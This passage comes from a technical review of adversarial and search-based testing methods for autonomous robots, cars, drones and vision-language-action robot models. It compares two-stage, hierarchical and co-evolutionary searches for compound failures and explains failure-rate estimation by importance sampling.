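Some of these hazards look compound. A worker who approaches the cell from the front steps on the mat and stops the robot, even if the mat is too narrow. To be harmed, the worker has to walk around the mat and reach behind the fence, and a wider mat would have prevented this. In the maintenance bay, however, the robot's elbow can hit a worker who simply enters the bay as intended, so the environment alone was probably enough to cause harm. Huck and colleagues ran their searches only on flawed cells, so that the same movements would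 be harmless in a sound cell is inferred from the cell's design.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger's *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) deals with mixed discrete and continuous choices. The worker carries parts to a robot, and a small vehicle takes them away. The discrete part of the worker's behaviour is a sequence of six steps, each of which is walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting or putting it down. The continuous part is the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. The search has three phases:

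1. It removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up. This cuts 4,096 sequences to 266.
2. It simulates the remaining sequences at normal speed and placement, starting with those closest to the intended work. Distance is the smallest number of basic errors (an added, missing, replaced or swapped step) that turns one sequence into the other.
3. It takes the riskiest sequences and adjusts the speed and placement to make them more dangerous.

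With 500 simulation runs, this search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for random search. The search probably lost its lead with 300 runs because Huck and colleagues reserved 60% of the runs for the second phase. With 500 runs, that was enough to try all 266 sequences once and leave 234 runs for the third phase, but with 300 runs it covered only 180 sequences. The 300-run search still had one advantage, since its hazards were an average of 2.6 errors away from the intended work instead of 3.0. The number of errors is a rough substitute for the missing probabilities.

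In all three studies, only the worker's behaviour varies during a search. A hybrid policy would first choose the width of the mat or the length of the fence, and then the worker's movements. The difficulty is the number of runs this would need. In the six cells, the tree search needed about 57 runs on average to find a flaw that was certain to be there. A hybrid policy with 500 runs and 50 possible layouts could give each layout only ten runs on average, and might abandon a dangerous layout before finding the movements that expose it. Searches in separate stages or on separate levels are meant to avoid this.

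### Two cars and several requirements

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, come close to a hybrid policy for traffic. They tested the InterFuser driving system in the CARLA simulator with two other cars. They describe each of these cars by two distances from the tested car and one of six manoeuvres: keeping lane, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, accelerating, slowing down or emergency braking.

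The distances are set only at the start of a run, and the learned policy chooses only the manoeuvres. Each of its 12 actions assigns one of the six manoeuvres to one of the two cars, and a run has five steps, so there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible action sequences. The policy can react to the cars' positions, but it cannot learn to place a car where emergency braking would be most dangerous. If it also chose the starting distances, as its first action, it would become a hybrid policy.

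Wu and colleagues mainly studied whether to combine several goals into one reward. They considered five requirements: keeping a safe distance, keeping enough time to avoid a collision, completing the route, driving smoothly and matching the speed of traffic. They trained policies to violate two requirements at a time on six roads. One method added the two rewards with equal weight. The other, envelope Q-learning, trained a single network to handle any weighting of the two.

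Both methods beat random search in a pilot study, and in many cases they were about equally effective. Envelope Q-learning tended to find more violations and a wider variety of scenarios, while the single-reward method found more severe ones. For compound failures, variety is probably more useful, because rewarding severity favours crashes with a single cause.

But a failure that violates two requirements at once is not necessarily compound. One emergency stop in good conditions could break the rules on both distance and smoothness, and both violations would have the same cause. Several of the violations, such as failing to finish the route, are not harms, so they could serve only as clues to where a crash may happen.

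The search also has no term for how likely a scenario is. Wu and colleagues keep the traffic plausible by placing cars at safe distances, enforcing speed limits and letting the simulator's autopilot carry out each manoeuvre. These rules exclude absurd behaviour but do not rank the permitted scenarios by likelihood.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A search is designed to find failures, so finding them in 5% of its runs does not show that the system fails 5% of the time. The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure rate either. If the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a million, the overall rate is one in a million if that is the only failing sequence, but one in 100 if there are 10,000 equally likely ones.

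*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2018) treats finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate problems. The tester chooses the starting conditions x, such as the shape of a race track or the humanoid's initial pose. If the tester knew f(x), the probability of failure from each starting condition, the quickest way to find a failure would be to repeatedly run the x with the highest f(x). Those runs would not help estimate the failure rate, because it depends on all the other starting conditions too.

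For the failure rate, they use importance sampling, an older statistical method for rare events. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution Q that favours dangerous ones, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ w_i c_i, with w_i = P(x_i) / Q(x_i).

Here c_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, and P is the distribution in ordinary use. The estimate is most precise when Q is proportional to P(x)√f(x).

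For example, suppose that fog is present on 1% of drives and causes a failure on 10% of those, while only one clear drive in 10,000 fails. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%. A tester who runs 500 foggy drives and 500 clear ones will see about 50 failures, nearly all in fog, for a raw rate of 5%. Each foggy failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so together they add 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1% to the estimate. The rest should come from clear drives, but in most such tests no clear drive will fail. In about one test in 20, one will, and its weight of 1.98 will raise the estimate to about 0.3%. A search that undersamples one kind of failure therefore gives an estimate that is usually too low and occasionally much too high.

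In practice f is unknown, and the finished agent fails too seldom for anyone to learn it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They tested the idea on a simulated racing car and on the humanoid:

| | Random testing | With the learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
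| Runs to estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor made finding a failure about 200 times more efficient for the car and over 3,000 times more efficient for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 times more efficient for the car and 34 times for the humanoid. Estimation gains less because it has to cover every kind of failure.

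The approach depends on the weaker agents failing in ways similar to the finished agent's. If the last stage of training introduced a new weakness, the predictor could miss it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

They varied only the starting conditions, so their method corresponds to choosing e. Searching over actions as well makes estimation much harder, because a run's weight becomes the product of one ratio for e and one for each action. If a search makes each of 20 harmful actions twice as likely as in ordinary use, the run has a weight of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few failures that the search seldom produces can then dominate the estimate. Without probabilities for the actions, the weights can't be computed, so the experiments with simulated workers show that hazards exist but not how often they would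 hurt anyone.

### Newer methods

Tree search has to start over in every new environment. Learned policies are the main extension of adaptive stress testing because they can reuse in one environment what they learned in another. Sitorus and colleagues use one to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. The policy steers several other ships independently, and its reward discourages abrupt turns. It does not have access to the full state of the simulation, which joins models from different suppliers and hides their inner workings, so it uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Sitorus and colleagues trained the policy on many traffic configurations and report that it also worked in different encounters and against another version of the collision-avoidance system. The policy does not choose the traffic configuration, but a hybrid policy built this way would not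 have to relearn how to cause a collision in each one.

Other work reduces the number of compute-heavy runs. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a surrogate, a lightweight model that predicts how a run will end. As real results come in, it retrains the surrogate if there are many and reweights the predictions if there are few. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new test by weighing the predicted danger against the uncertainty of the prediction. A poor initial surrogate can slow the method down on very complex systems.

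*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) targets agents that almost never fail. Its method, Priority Random Testing, assumes that failures cluster. For each setting, the tester names the value they consider most likely to cause failure and states how confident they are. The method favours those values while keeping the tests spread out. This should work well when individual values make failure likely on their own, but it may be less suited to compound failures because the tester judges each setting separately.

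## Learning the actions first and varying the environment second

A hybrid policy has to learn which actions do harm and which environments are dangerous at the same time. A two-stage search instead learns harmful actions first, in ordinary environments, then replays them while varying the environment. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to test automated driving. The controller under test drives one car on a simulated two-lane highway, and the adversarial agent drives the only other car.

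### Stage one: learning to cause avoidable collisions

At each step, the adversary changes lane to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or carries on as before. It observes the position and velocity of both cars and learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. A run lasts at most 40 steps.

An adversary that earned a reward for every collision could simply swerve into the other car. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore give the main reward only for collisions that the system under test had room to avoid. When both cars are in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

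d_safe = ½(v_l²/a_l − v_f²/a_f) + v_f τ + d_min.

Here v_l and v_f are the speeds of the leading and following cars. Their maximum braking rates, a_l and a_f, are both −5 m/s². The reaction time τ is 0.2 s and the minimum gap d_min is 5 m. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the braking terms cancel and the safe gap is 5 + 5 = 10 m. If the follower travels at 29 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, the safe gap is 44.1 + 5.8 + 5, or about 55 m. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance for cars in different lanes.

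Three rules then decide whether a collision was unfair. They use signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that change over time. The symbol ◇ means "at some moment between the start of the run and the collision", and ∧ means "and". The search discards a collision if any of these is true:

- Unsafe cut-in: ◇(the adversary cuts in ahead ∧ the gap is below the safe distance).
- Unsafe braking: ◇(the adversary is ahead in the same lane ∧ it brakes ∧ the gap is below the safe distance).
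- Rear hit: ◇(the system under test is ahead in the same lane ∧ the adversary accelerates).

Any other collision is valid. The rules can be too strict because they apply to the whole run. If the adversary brakes too close early on and the system under test copes, the rules still discard a later, avoidable collision.

The total reward for a run is Σ R_coll(t) + R_valid. At each step, R_coll is (d_safe − d)/d_safe if the distance d between the cars is below the safe distance d_safe, and zero otherwise. R_valid is 30 for a valid collision and −(d_safe − d)/5 for an unfair one, with d measured when the adversary began the unsafe manoeuvre. With a safe distance of 10 m, an adversary that is 6 m away receives 0.4 per step, or 16 if it stays there for all 40 steps. The penalty for an unfair collision from that distance is only 0.8, so the main deterrent is missing the bonus of 30.

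Unlike adaptive stress testing, Dynasto has no reward term for probable actions, so it cannot rank valid collisions by how likely they are.

### Stage two: replaying the actions from new starting conditions

For each valid collision, the method records the starting conditions and the adversary's action at every step. A genetic algorithm then searches for other starting conditions in which the recorded actions also cause a valid collision. It keeps a population of 100 candidates, scores each one, and makes new candidates by combining and slightly altering the best.

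Each candidate is a list of 11 numbers. Ten give the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of both cars, and the eleventh identifies a recorded run. The algorithm scales every number to between 0 and 1 using x = (p − p_min)/(p_max − p_min), where p is the real value, and rounds lanes and recorded runs to the nearest whole number. To score a candidate, the simulator places the cars and replays the adversary's actions while the system under test reacts as usual. The score is the stage-one reward.

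The starting conditions vary much more in stage two than in stage one:

| Starting condition | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each car | 25 m/s | 20 to 29 m/s |
| Heading | Straight ahead | Up to 0.08 radians (4.6°) to either side |
| Position of the system under test | 247 to 263 m | 247 to 304 m |
| Position of the adversary | 295 to 327 m | 295 to 364 m |

The paper gives the adversary's lowest position in stage two as 395, which is greater than the highest position. The table uses 295 instead, on the assumption that 395 is a misprint.

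On that assumption, the adversary can start just ahead of the system under test. Suppose the system under test starts at 29 m/s behind an adversary at 20 m/s in the same lane. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it needs about 10 m of clear road to avoid a collision. If it has less and the adversary keeps its speed, a collision may be unavoidable, but none of the three rules discards the case, because each requires the adversary to cut in, brake or accelerate. Such cases may be rare. Humeniuk and colleagues watched recordings from the groups of failures and attributed the failures to unsafe driving by the system under test.

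### What the experiment found

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two controllers, one trained to drive alongside one ordinary car and the other alongside four defensive cars. Every search method had a budget of 4,000 "steps" or "test executions" (the paper uses both terms), which Dynasto split into 3,000 for learning and 1,000 for the genetic algorithm. The unit is almost certainly a whole run, because 1,000 single steps would cover only 25 full-length runs, too few to score one population of 100. Each experiment had at least ten repeats.

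Dynasto found the most valid collisions, followed by the learner from stage one used alone for the whole budget. Next came a genetic algorithm alone, which evolved the adversary's list of actions before each run, and then an earlier learning method that rewarded all collisions equally. Random actions found the fewest.

Dynasto also beat co-evolution, in which the learner and a genetic algorithm improve the actions and the starting conditions at the same time. The paper gives several figures for Dynasto's lead, which belong to different comparisons:

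| More valid failures found by Dynasto | Compared with | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | Learning alone | Both |
| Up to 70% | Learning alone | The larger gain of the two |
| About 78% | Learning alone, and also co-evolution | Second |
| 11.4% | Co-evolution | First |
| 31% | Replayed actions with random starting conditions | Second |

The two figures for the gain over learning alone do not quite agree, because 78% is higher than the supposed maximum of 70%. Humeniuk and colleagues do not explain the difference. A gain between 60% and 80% is a reasonable reading.

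The table also shows that co-evolution performed unevenly across controllers. On the first controller, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more failures than learning alone but only 11.4% more than co-evolution, so co-evolution must have found roughly 45% to 50% more than learning alone. On the second controller, co-evolution found about the same number as learning alone.

A count of failures can overstate how varied the failures are. Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before a collision. A wider range of starting conditions makes these positions and speeds vary more, so two collisions with the same cause are more likely to be counted as different.

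A second analysis is less open to this objection. It describes each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups failures whose sequences can be made to match with few changes. About 200 failures per controller fell into roughly 12 groups, including failing to brake for a slowing car and changing lane into an occupied space. Dynasto found about 20% more groups than co-evolution and 50% more than learning alone. It found about 10% more groups with the genetic algorithm than with random starting conditions, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the genetic algorithm seems to have found more failures of the same kinds.

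### Why co-evolution was less steady

Humeniuk and colleagues report that co-evolution sometimes found more failures than Dynasto, but its results varied more between repeats and depended more on how the search began. They attribute Dynasto's consistency to optimising one part at a time.

This probably happens because, in co-evolution, each part is judged by how well it works with the other, which keeps changing. The genetic algorithm may drop short starting gaps because the adversary has not yet learned to brake at the right moment, and few are left once it has. The genetic algorithm also makes learning harder for the adversary by changing the situations in which it learns. In a two-stage search, the recorded actions stay the same throughout stage two, so a good score for a set of starting conditions stays valid.

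Co-evolution has worked well in other experiments. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested a driving system by replacing its object detector's output with scripted output. One population contained driving scenarios, each with seven settings such as weather and road shape. The other contained detector outputs, each describing up to two obstacles, with 11 numbers per obstacle. A detector mistake may be harmless in one scenario and dangerous in another, so this is a search for combinations of behaviour and environment, where the behaviour is that of one part of the system under test.

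A scenario has no score of its own, so the method pairs it with several detector outputs and scores the pairs. For each population, it keeps an archive of up to three partners, which contains the best individual and some randomly chosen ones that differ enough from it and from each other. This reduces the risk of dropping a good scenario because it was paired with an unsuitable detector output.

Sharifi and colleagues searched for combinations near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which they set at a 10% chance of coming within 1.5 m of the car in front. With 1,300 simulations and the loosest definition of "near", co-evolution found an average of 315 distinct combinations. A standard genetic algorithm with a single population found 94, and random search found 19. Under a much stricter definition of "near", the standard algorithm found 12 and co-evolution found none.

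Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, also kept two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or turning day into night. Their method ran each scenario with and without the change and checked whether the driving system responded as expected, for example by slowing down by at least 20%. An unexpected response counted as a violation, whether or not it was harmful. With 200 simulations, co-evolution found 83% more distinct violations than a standard genetic algorithm and 87% more than random search. Every result includes a run without the change, so the method already fills one of the clean cells that a two-by-two test needs.

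Neither result contradicts Dynasto's. Both studies compared co-evolution with a standard genetic algorithm and random search, not with a two-stage search. Both populations in each study also consisted of fixed lists of values, so a pair gave much the same result each time the search tried it. In Dynasto's co-evolution, one part was a neural network that behaved differently after each round of learning. Co-evolution may therefore be a good choice when the tester can write both parts as lists, but riskier when a policy that is still learning chooses the actions.

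### When recorded actions cannot react

In stage two, the system under test still reacts to the adversary, but the adversary only replays its recorded actions. Suppose the recorded adversary cuts in after five seconds, just ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the car starts at 20 m/s instead and keeps its speed, it will be 25 m further back when the adversary cuts in, and the manoeuvre will probably be harmless. If the car starts 10 m further forward, the adversary may cut in below the safe distance, and the rules will discard any collision. Replay therefore works best in environments where the timing stays close to the original. A replay without a collision does not show that an environment is safe, because an adversary that waited for the right moment might still have caused one.

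The car that poses the main threat may also change during a run. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that keeps reassessing which nearby car should act as the adversary, because its first choice may stop mattering. In one example, the method switched to a closer car after that car had been the bigger threat for several frames. A recording of the adversary's actions cannot make that switch. Qin, Aréchiga and Deshmukh (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, report that trained adversaries can still cause failures when the environment or the system under test differs from the one they trained with. Recording only their actions loses much of this ability.

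A two-stage search can avoid the problem by keeping the trained policy instead of its recorded actions. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) did this for drones that land on a marker. Its first stage trained an adversary in a simplified simulator to move an object, such as a person, dog or bird, so that it hid the marker or hit the drone. A genetic algorithm then varied the weather, the marker's position, and the objects' types, speeds and starting points, while copies of the adversary steered the objects live. A test counted as a violation if the drone hit something or landed more than 1.5 m from the marker.

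Liang and colleagues also tested each part of the search without the other. The violation rates on their two maps, a sports court and a lawn, were:

| | Objects moved without a trained adversary | Trained adversary moved the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 9.37% and 8.52% | 14.19% and 13.53% |
| Evolved environments | 14.25% and 9.23% | 20.60% and 17.11% |

The table is laid out as a two-by-two test, but its factors are two parts of a search method, not two causes of a crash. The interaction contrast is 1.5 percentage points on the court and 2.9 on the lawn. Each rate comes from three repeats of 400 tests. If the tests were independent, the standard error of each contrast would be about 2 points, so the benefits of the two parts roughly add. The comparison is imperfect because the genetic algorithm without the trained adversary also chose the objects' destinations.

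The live adversary raised the violation rate and also exposed more kinds of failure. Of the methods that Liang and colleagues compared, only the two that used it found collisions with moving objects, or crashes of the planning software when an object moved under the drone during landing. Their results also support dividing the search. A single policy that controlled both the weather and the objects reached violation rates of only 12.75% and 5.94%, the second lower than the rate for random search. It needed 4,200 training runs to settle on a strategy, compared with 800 for the adversary that controlled only an object.

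Neither team compared live and replayed actions on the same system, so it is unclear how many failures Dynasto missed by replaying. Replaying does make it easier to work out causes. If the actions stay the same and only the starting conditions change, any difference in the outcome comes from the starting conditions or from chance. A live adversary changes its actions when the environment changes, so both vary at once.

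### Whether the extra failures are compound

One search method can appear better than another because researchers treated the two slightly differently. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an experiment in which MORLOT, a learning method that controlled another car, a pedestrian and the weather, had beaten random search. The original software's default setting for detecting collisions missed many of those that random search had caused. On one route, random search found an average of 1.7 violations with that setting and 6.2 with the simulator's own collision sensors, while MORLOT found 6.15. MORLOT's advantage had come from how collisions were measured, but the researchers then redesigned the learner, and the new version did beat random search.

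Dynasto's comparisons use the same simulator, budget and validity rules for every method, but not the same starting conditions. Learning alone used the narrow range from stage one, while Dynasto used a quarter of its budget on the wider range. Some of Dynasto's extra failures may come from searching this wider range. On the first controller, even random variation of the starting conditions found significantly more failures than learning alone. On the second, it found about 36% more, based on the reported percentages (1.78/1.31 = 1.36), but the difference was not statistically significant.

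The wider range does not fully explain why the two-stage search found more failures, because co-evolution also used that range and did no better than learning alone on the second controller. The evidence that a two-stage search finds more failures is therefore fairly good, at least for two controllers in a two-dimensional simulator with one other car.

The evidence that those failures are compound is much weaker. None of the methods combined an ordinary driver with the wider starting conditions, so the study has no results for ordinary behaviour in a poor environment. The genetic algorithm alone does not provide them, because it searched over actions. Humeniuk and colleagues also did not take a failure from stage two and restore one factor to normal to see whether the collision disappeared.

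A more basic difficulty is that stage two replays only actions that already caused a valid collision in stage one. If the baseline is the starting conditions of that first collision, unsafe behaviour has already caused a failure in the ordinary environment, so no failure in stage two can be compound. The new starting conditions may change where or how the cars collide, but they were not needed to cause a collision. A failure could still be compound relative to another baseline, such as the middle of the stage-one range, if the same actions are harmless there, but checking this would require a new run.

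The missing runs would take little effort. For each failure, the tester would replay the recorded actions from the baseline, then run an ordinary driver from the new starting conditions. Even if all of the roughly 200 failures per controller came from stage two, this would take about 400 runs, a tenth of the original budget, plus a few runs of the baseline.

A tester who wants compound failures could also have stage one save runs in which the adversary nearly caused a collision from ordinary starting conditions, instead of runs that ended in one. Stage two would then look for starting conditions that turn these near misses into collisions. Every failure it found would come with a collision-free run of the same behaviour in an ordinary environment, so the tester would only have to test the ordinary driver and the baseline.

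## Letting one level choose the environment and another the actions

A two-stage search settles on harmful actions before it varies the environment, so it can miss actions that do harm only in an unusual environment. A hierarchical search has two levels that both keep learning throughout. The upper level picks an environment configuration, the lower level chooses the adversarial agent's actions for one run (an episode) in that environment, and the outcome updates both levels.

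A hybrid policy also chooses the environment first and the actions afterwards, but a single learner makes both choices. Separate levels can use different methods, such as a table of scores for the environments and a neural network for the actions. They can also work at different speeds, so the upper level might keep the same environment for 20 episodes before choosing again.

### The algorithm

In its simplest form, with one episode per choice of environment, the search runs as follows:

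```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    e = upper level's choice of environment
    s = start(e)
    total = 0
    until the episode ends:
        a = lower level's choice of action, given s and e
        total = total + log P(a | s, e)
        s = f(s, a, e)
    if the system under test failed:
        total = total + R_E
        save e and the actions
    otherwise:
        total = total − d
    update the lower level with total
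    update the upper level with total + log P(e)
```

As in adaptive stress testing, R_E is the bonus for a failure and d is the miss distance. The lower level's reward builds up over the episode, while the upper level makes one choice and gets one reward, which is the lower level's total plus log P(e). Both levels therefore search for the most likely combination of environment and actions that leads to failure.

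The tester could give the levels different goals, but the levels might then work against each other. For example, if only the upper level had to favour likely conditions, the lower level would soon learn to swerve into the other car in good weather.

### Choosing environments with a bandit

The upper level can be a bandit algorithm, which keeps an average reward for each configuration. It chooses between configurations by the rule that Monte Carlo tree search uses at each node, which favours those with high averages and those seldom tried.

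A bandit works well for a short list of configurations. But it treats them as unrelated, so a crash in light fog does not make it more likely to try dense fog.

### Choosing environments with a learned policy

A neural network can instead learn to build a configuration one setting at a time. Much of the work on this builds on PAIRED, a method from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. PAIRED trains an agent rather than testing a finished one. In the main experiment, a network called the adversary places the agent, the goal and the walls in a maze. The agent in training, called the protagonist, then tries to reach the goal.

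If the adversary earned a reward whenever the protagonist failed, it could simply wall off the goal. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, show a maze of this kind, from which the protagonist can learn nothing. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score.

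In an impossible maze, both agents score zero, so the regret is zero. The adversary's reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If quicker solutions score higher, the easiest such maze has the highest regret, so the mazes become harder only as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on mazes designed by a person. In one maze, called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a purely hostile adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none.

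A tester could use this reward by putting the system under test in the protagonist's place and a more careful controller in the antagonist's. The upper level would then get no reward for a crash that neither controller could avoid. It would also get none for an avoidable crash if both controllers crashed, so the second controller has to be good. High regret would not show that a failure is compound, because both controllers face the same environment and the same adversarial agent.

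An adversary that learns to choose environments is hard to train. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the adversary has to choose more than 169 settings for a maze before it gets any reward. The protagonist and antagonist also keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. The adversary tends to settle too early on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, its early tracks favoured the antagonist so strongly that the protagonist never caught up, and after five million training steps it still could not drive simple round tracks.

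Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with an evolutionary one, which generates random environments and then edits the promising ones. On mazes with up to 60 walls, the evolutionary adversary did worse than a learned adversary with a bonus for varied choices, but on a simulated walking task it did better than the original PAIRED. Neither method is clearly the better choice for an upper level.

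### Choosing environments from an evolving archive

An archive stores many dangerous environments and sorts them to keep the collection varied. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive to test models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. If a change would make the instruction false, such as moving a bowl away from the plate it should be "next to", Q-DEG makes the smallest correction that keeps the instruction true.

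The archive is a 100-by-100 grid. The robot model's internal activity at the start of a run determines each environment's cell. Q-DEG is designed to fill as many cells as possible with environments that often cause failure, so finding the same weakness repeatedly adds little. When the search gets stuck, it restarts from the most dangerous environment in one of the filled cells.

Each environment gets four runs, and its score is the share of them that fail. Only five scores are possible, so if a new environment had to beat the best one in its cell to get any credit, most would get none and the search would have little to learn from. Q-DEG therefore credits each environment with the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold that starts at zero and rises slowly. If the first environment in a cell scores 0.75, the threshold moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.075. A second environment in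 that cell that scores 0.5 then gets a credit of 0.425.

If all four runs fail, the score is zero, because the task may be impossible. This rule also lowers the average score of environments where the task is possible but the robot usually fails. If the robot fails with probability q, the average score is q − q⁴, which is highest when q is about 63%. An environment in which the robot fails 90% of the time averages 0.24, almost the same as one in which it fails 25% of the time. This suits Zhao and colleagues because they retrain the robot model on its own successes in hard environments. A tester looking for the most dangerous environments would need more runs per environment or another way to check for impossible tasks.

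Q-DEG has no adversarial agent, so it has only the upper level, which chooses the environment. A hierarchical search could use the same kind of archive, but each environment's score would change as the lower level learned.

### How the search can abandon the right environment

Suppose there are ten weather settings and only fog combined with hard braking causes a crash. Before training, the lower level brakes hard in 10% of episodes. After ten episodes in fog, there is a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance that the upper level has had no crash to learn from.

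Whether the upper level then abandons fog depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose fog occurs on 5% of ordinary drives and clear weather on 50%, R_E is 100, and the reward leaves out the miss distance. The lower level's log probabilities are about the same in both settings, so they cancel. Without a crash, fog earns log 0.05 = −3.0 and clear weather earns log 0.5 = −0.7, so fog looks worse. With one crash in ten episodes, fog would average 10 − 3.0 = 7.0, far more than clear weather. The upper level's decision therefore depends on whether a crash happens to occur in fog early on.

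Once the upper level has stopped choosing fog, the lower level makes the mistake worse. If ordinary drivers brake hard on one drive in 100, hard braking reduces the lower level's reward by log 0.99 − log 0.01, or about 4.6. In clear weather nothing offsets this penalty, so the lower level learns to avoid hard braking. If its rate of hard braking falls from 10% to 1%, the next ten episodes in fog have a 90% chance of producing no crash.

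Choosing the environment at one level and the actions at another creates a credit-assignment problem. The outcome depends on both choices, but a single reward does not show which was responsible. For example, a harmless episode in fog lowers the score for fog, even though gentle braking was the reason nothing happened.

A two-level search is especially likely to miss compound failures, because they require both unsafe behaviour and a poor environment. If the search starts from gentle braking in clear weather, for example, neither level can cause a crash by changing only its own choice. If each level only adapts to the other's current choice, the search has the same weakness as one-factor-at-a-time testing, however many episodes it runs.

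### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to give every configuration a minimum number of episodes. Reducing the chance of missing the crash below 5% takes 29 episodes in fog, or 290 in total if all ten weather settings get the same number. If the lower level brakes hard in only 1% of episodes, these numbers rise to 299 and 2,990. Minimums are therefore practical only when the untrained lower level sometimes finds the harmful action by luck.

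Early results also become outdated as the lower level learns. Ten harmless episodes in fog with an untrained lower level are little evidence that fog is safe once that level has learned to brake hard. The upper level should give recent episodes more weight and occasionally retry environments it has rejected.

Rewarding varied choices with an entropy bonus can also keep the search exploring. Mediratta and colleagues added this bonus to PAIRED in a maze task with a limit of 25 walls, and the average success rate on 12 test mazes rose from 24% to 45%. However, they gave the bonus to the two agents as well as the adversary, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from better exploration of environments. Making the protagonist also imitate the antagonist raised the rate to 59%, close to the 64% of a leading method that replays difficult random mazes. Imitation without the bonus lowered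 the rate from 24% to 18%.

### Telling the lower level which environment it is in

A lower level that does not observe the configuration has to use the same behaviour in all of them. In the example, hard braking earns 100 in fog and nothing elsewhere, and always incurs a penalty of 4.6. If the upper level chooses fog in less than about 4.6% of episodes, the average gain is smaller than the penalty, and the lower level learns never to brake hard.

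Forced exploration alone may not prevent this. Suppose the upper level chooses clear weather in four fifths of episodes and picks one of the ten settings at random in the rest. Fog then makes up only 2% of episodes, so hard braking brings an average reward of 2 but a penalty of 4.6.

If the lower level receives the configuration as an input, it can learn to brake hard in fog and gently elsewhere. In fog, hard braking gains 100 and incurs a penalty of 4.6, however rarely fog occurs. But the lower level has less experience to learn from in each configuration, unless it can apply what it learned in similar ones.

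### Rewarding near misses

A margin-based reward can guide both levels before the first crash. Taking the final gap from the earlier braking example as the miss distance gives these totals:

| | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | −35.7 | −15.3 |
| Fog | −18.0 | 92.4 |

Now either change improves the reward on its own. The upper level can learn to choose fog before any vehicle brakes hard, and the lower level can learn to brake hard in clear weather, so it no longer matters which level learns first.

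This works because fog and hard braking each reduce the gap on their own. Some compound failures show no partial effect when only one factor is present. For example, a destructive command on a test database loses no real data, and neither does an ordinary command on a live one. Unless the tester can define a margin that changes with each factor, the search has to find the pair by chance.

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on margin-based rewards. Its system, AdvScene, learns to choose where one extra car is at the start of a simulated drive and where that car is heading. Fixed driving policies, none of them trained to cause crashes, then control every vehicle. The reward is 1 for a collision in which the front of the tested car hits something, between 0.40 and 0.85 for a short time to collision, and up to 0.3 for merely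 getting closer.

With the full reward and one pair of driving policies, the time to collision fell below three seconds in 10.0% of scenes. Without the reward for a short time to collision, this fell to 7.1%, which is unsurprising because that term rewarded what was being measured. Without the reward for getting closer, it was 9.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate of at-fault collisions fell from 0.71% to 0.51% without the first term and to 0.40% without the second, only two or three fewer collisions per thousand scenes.

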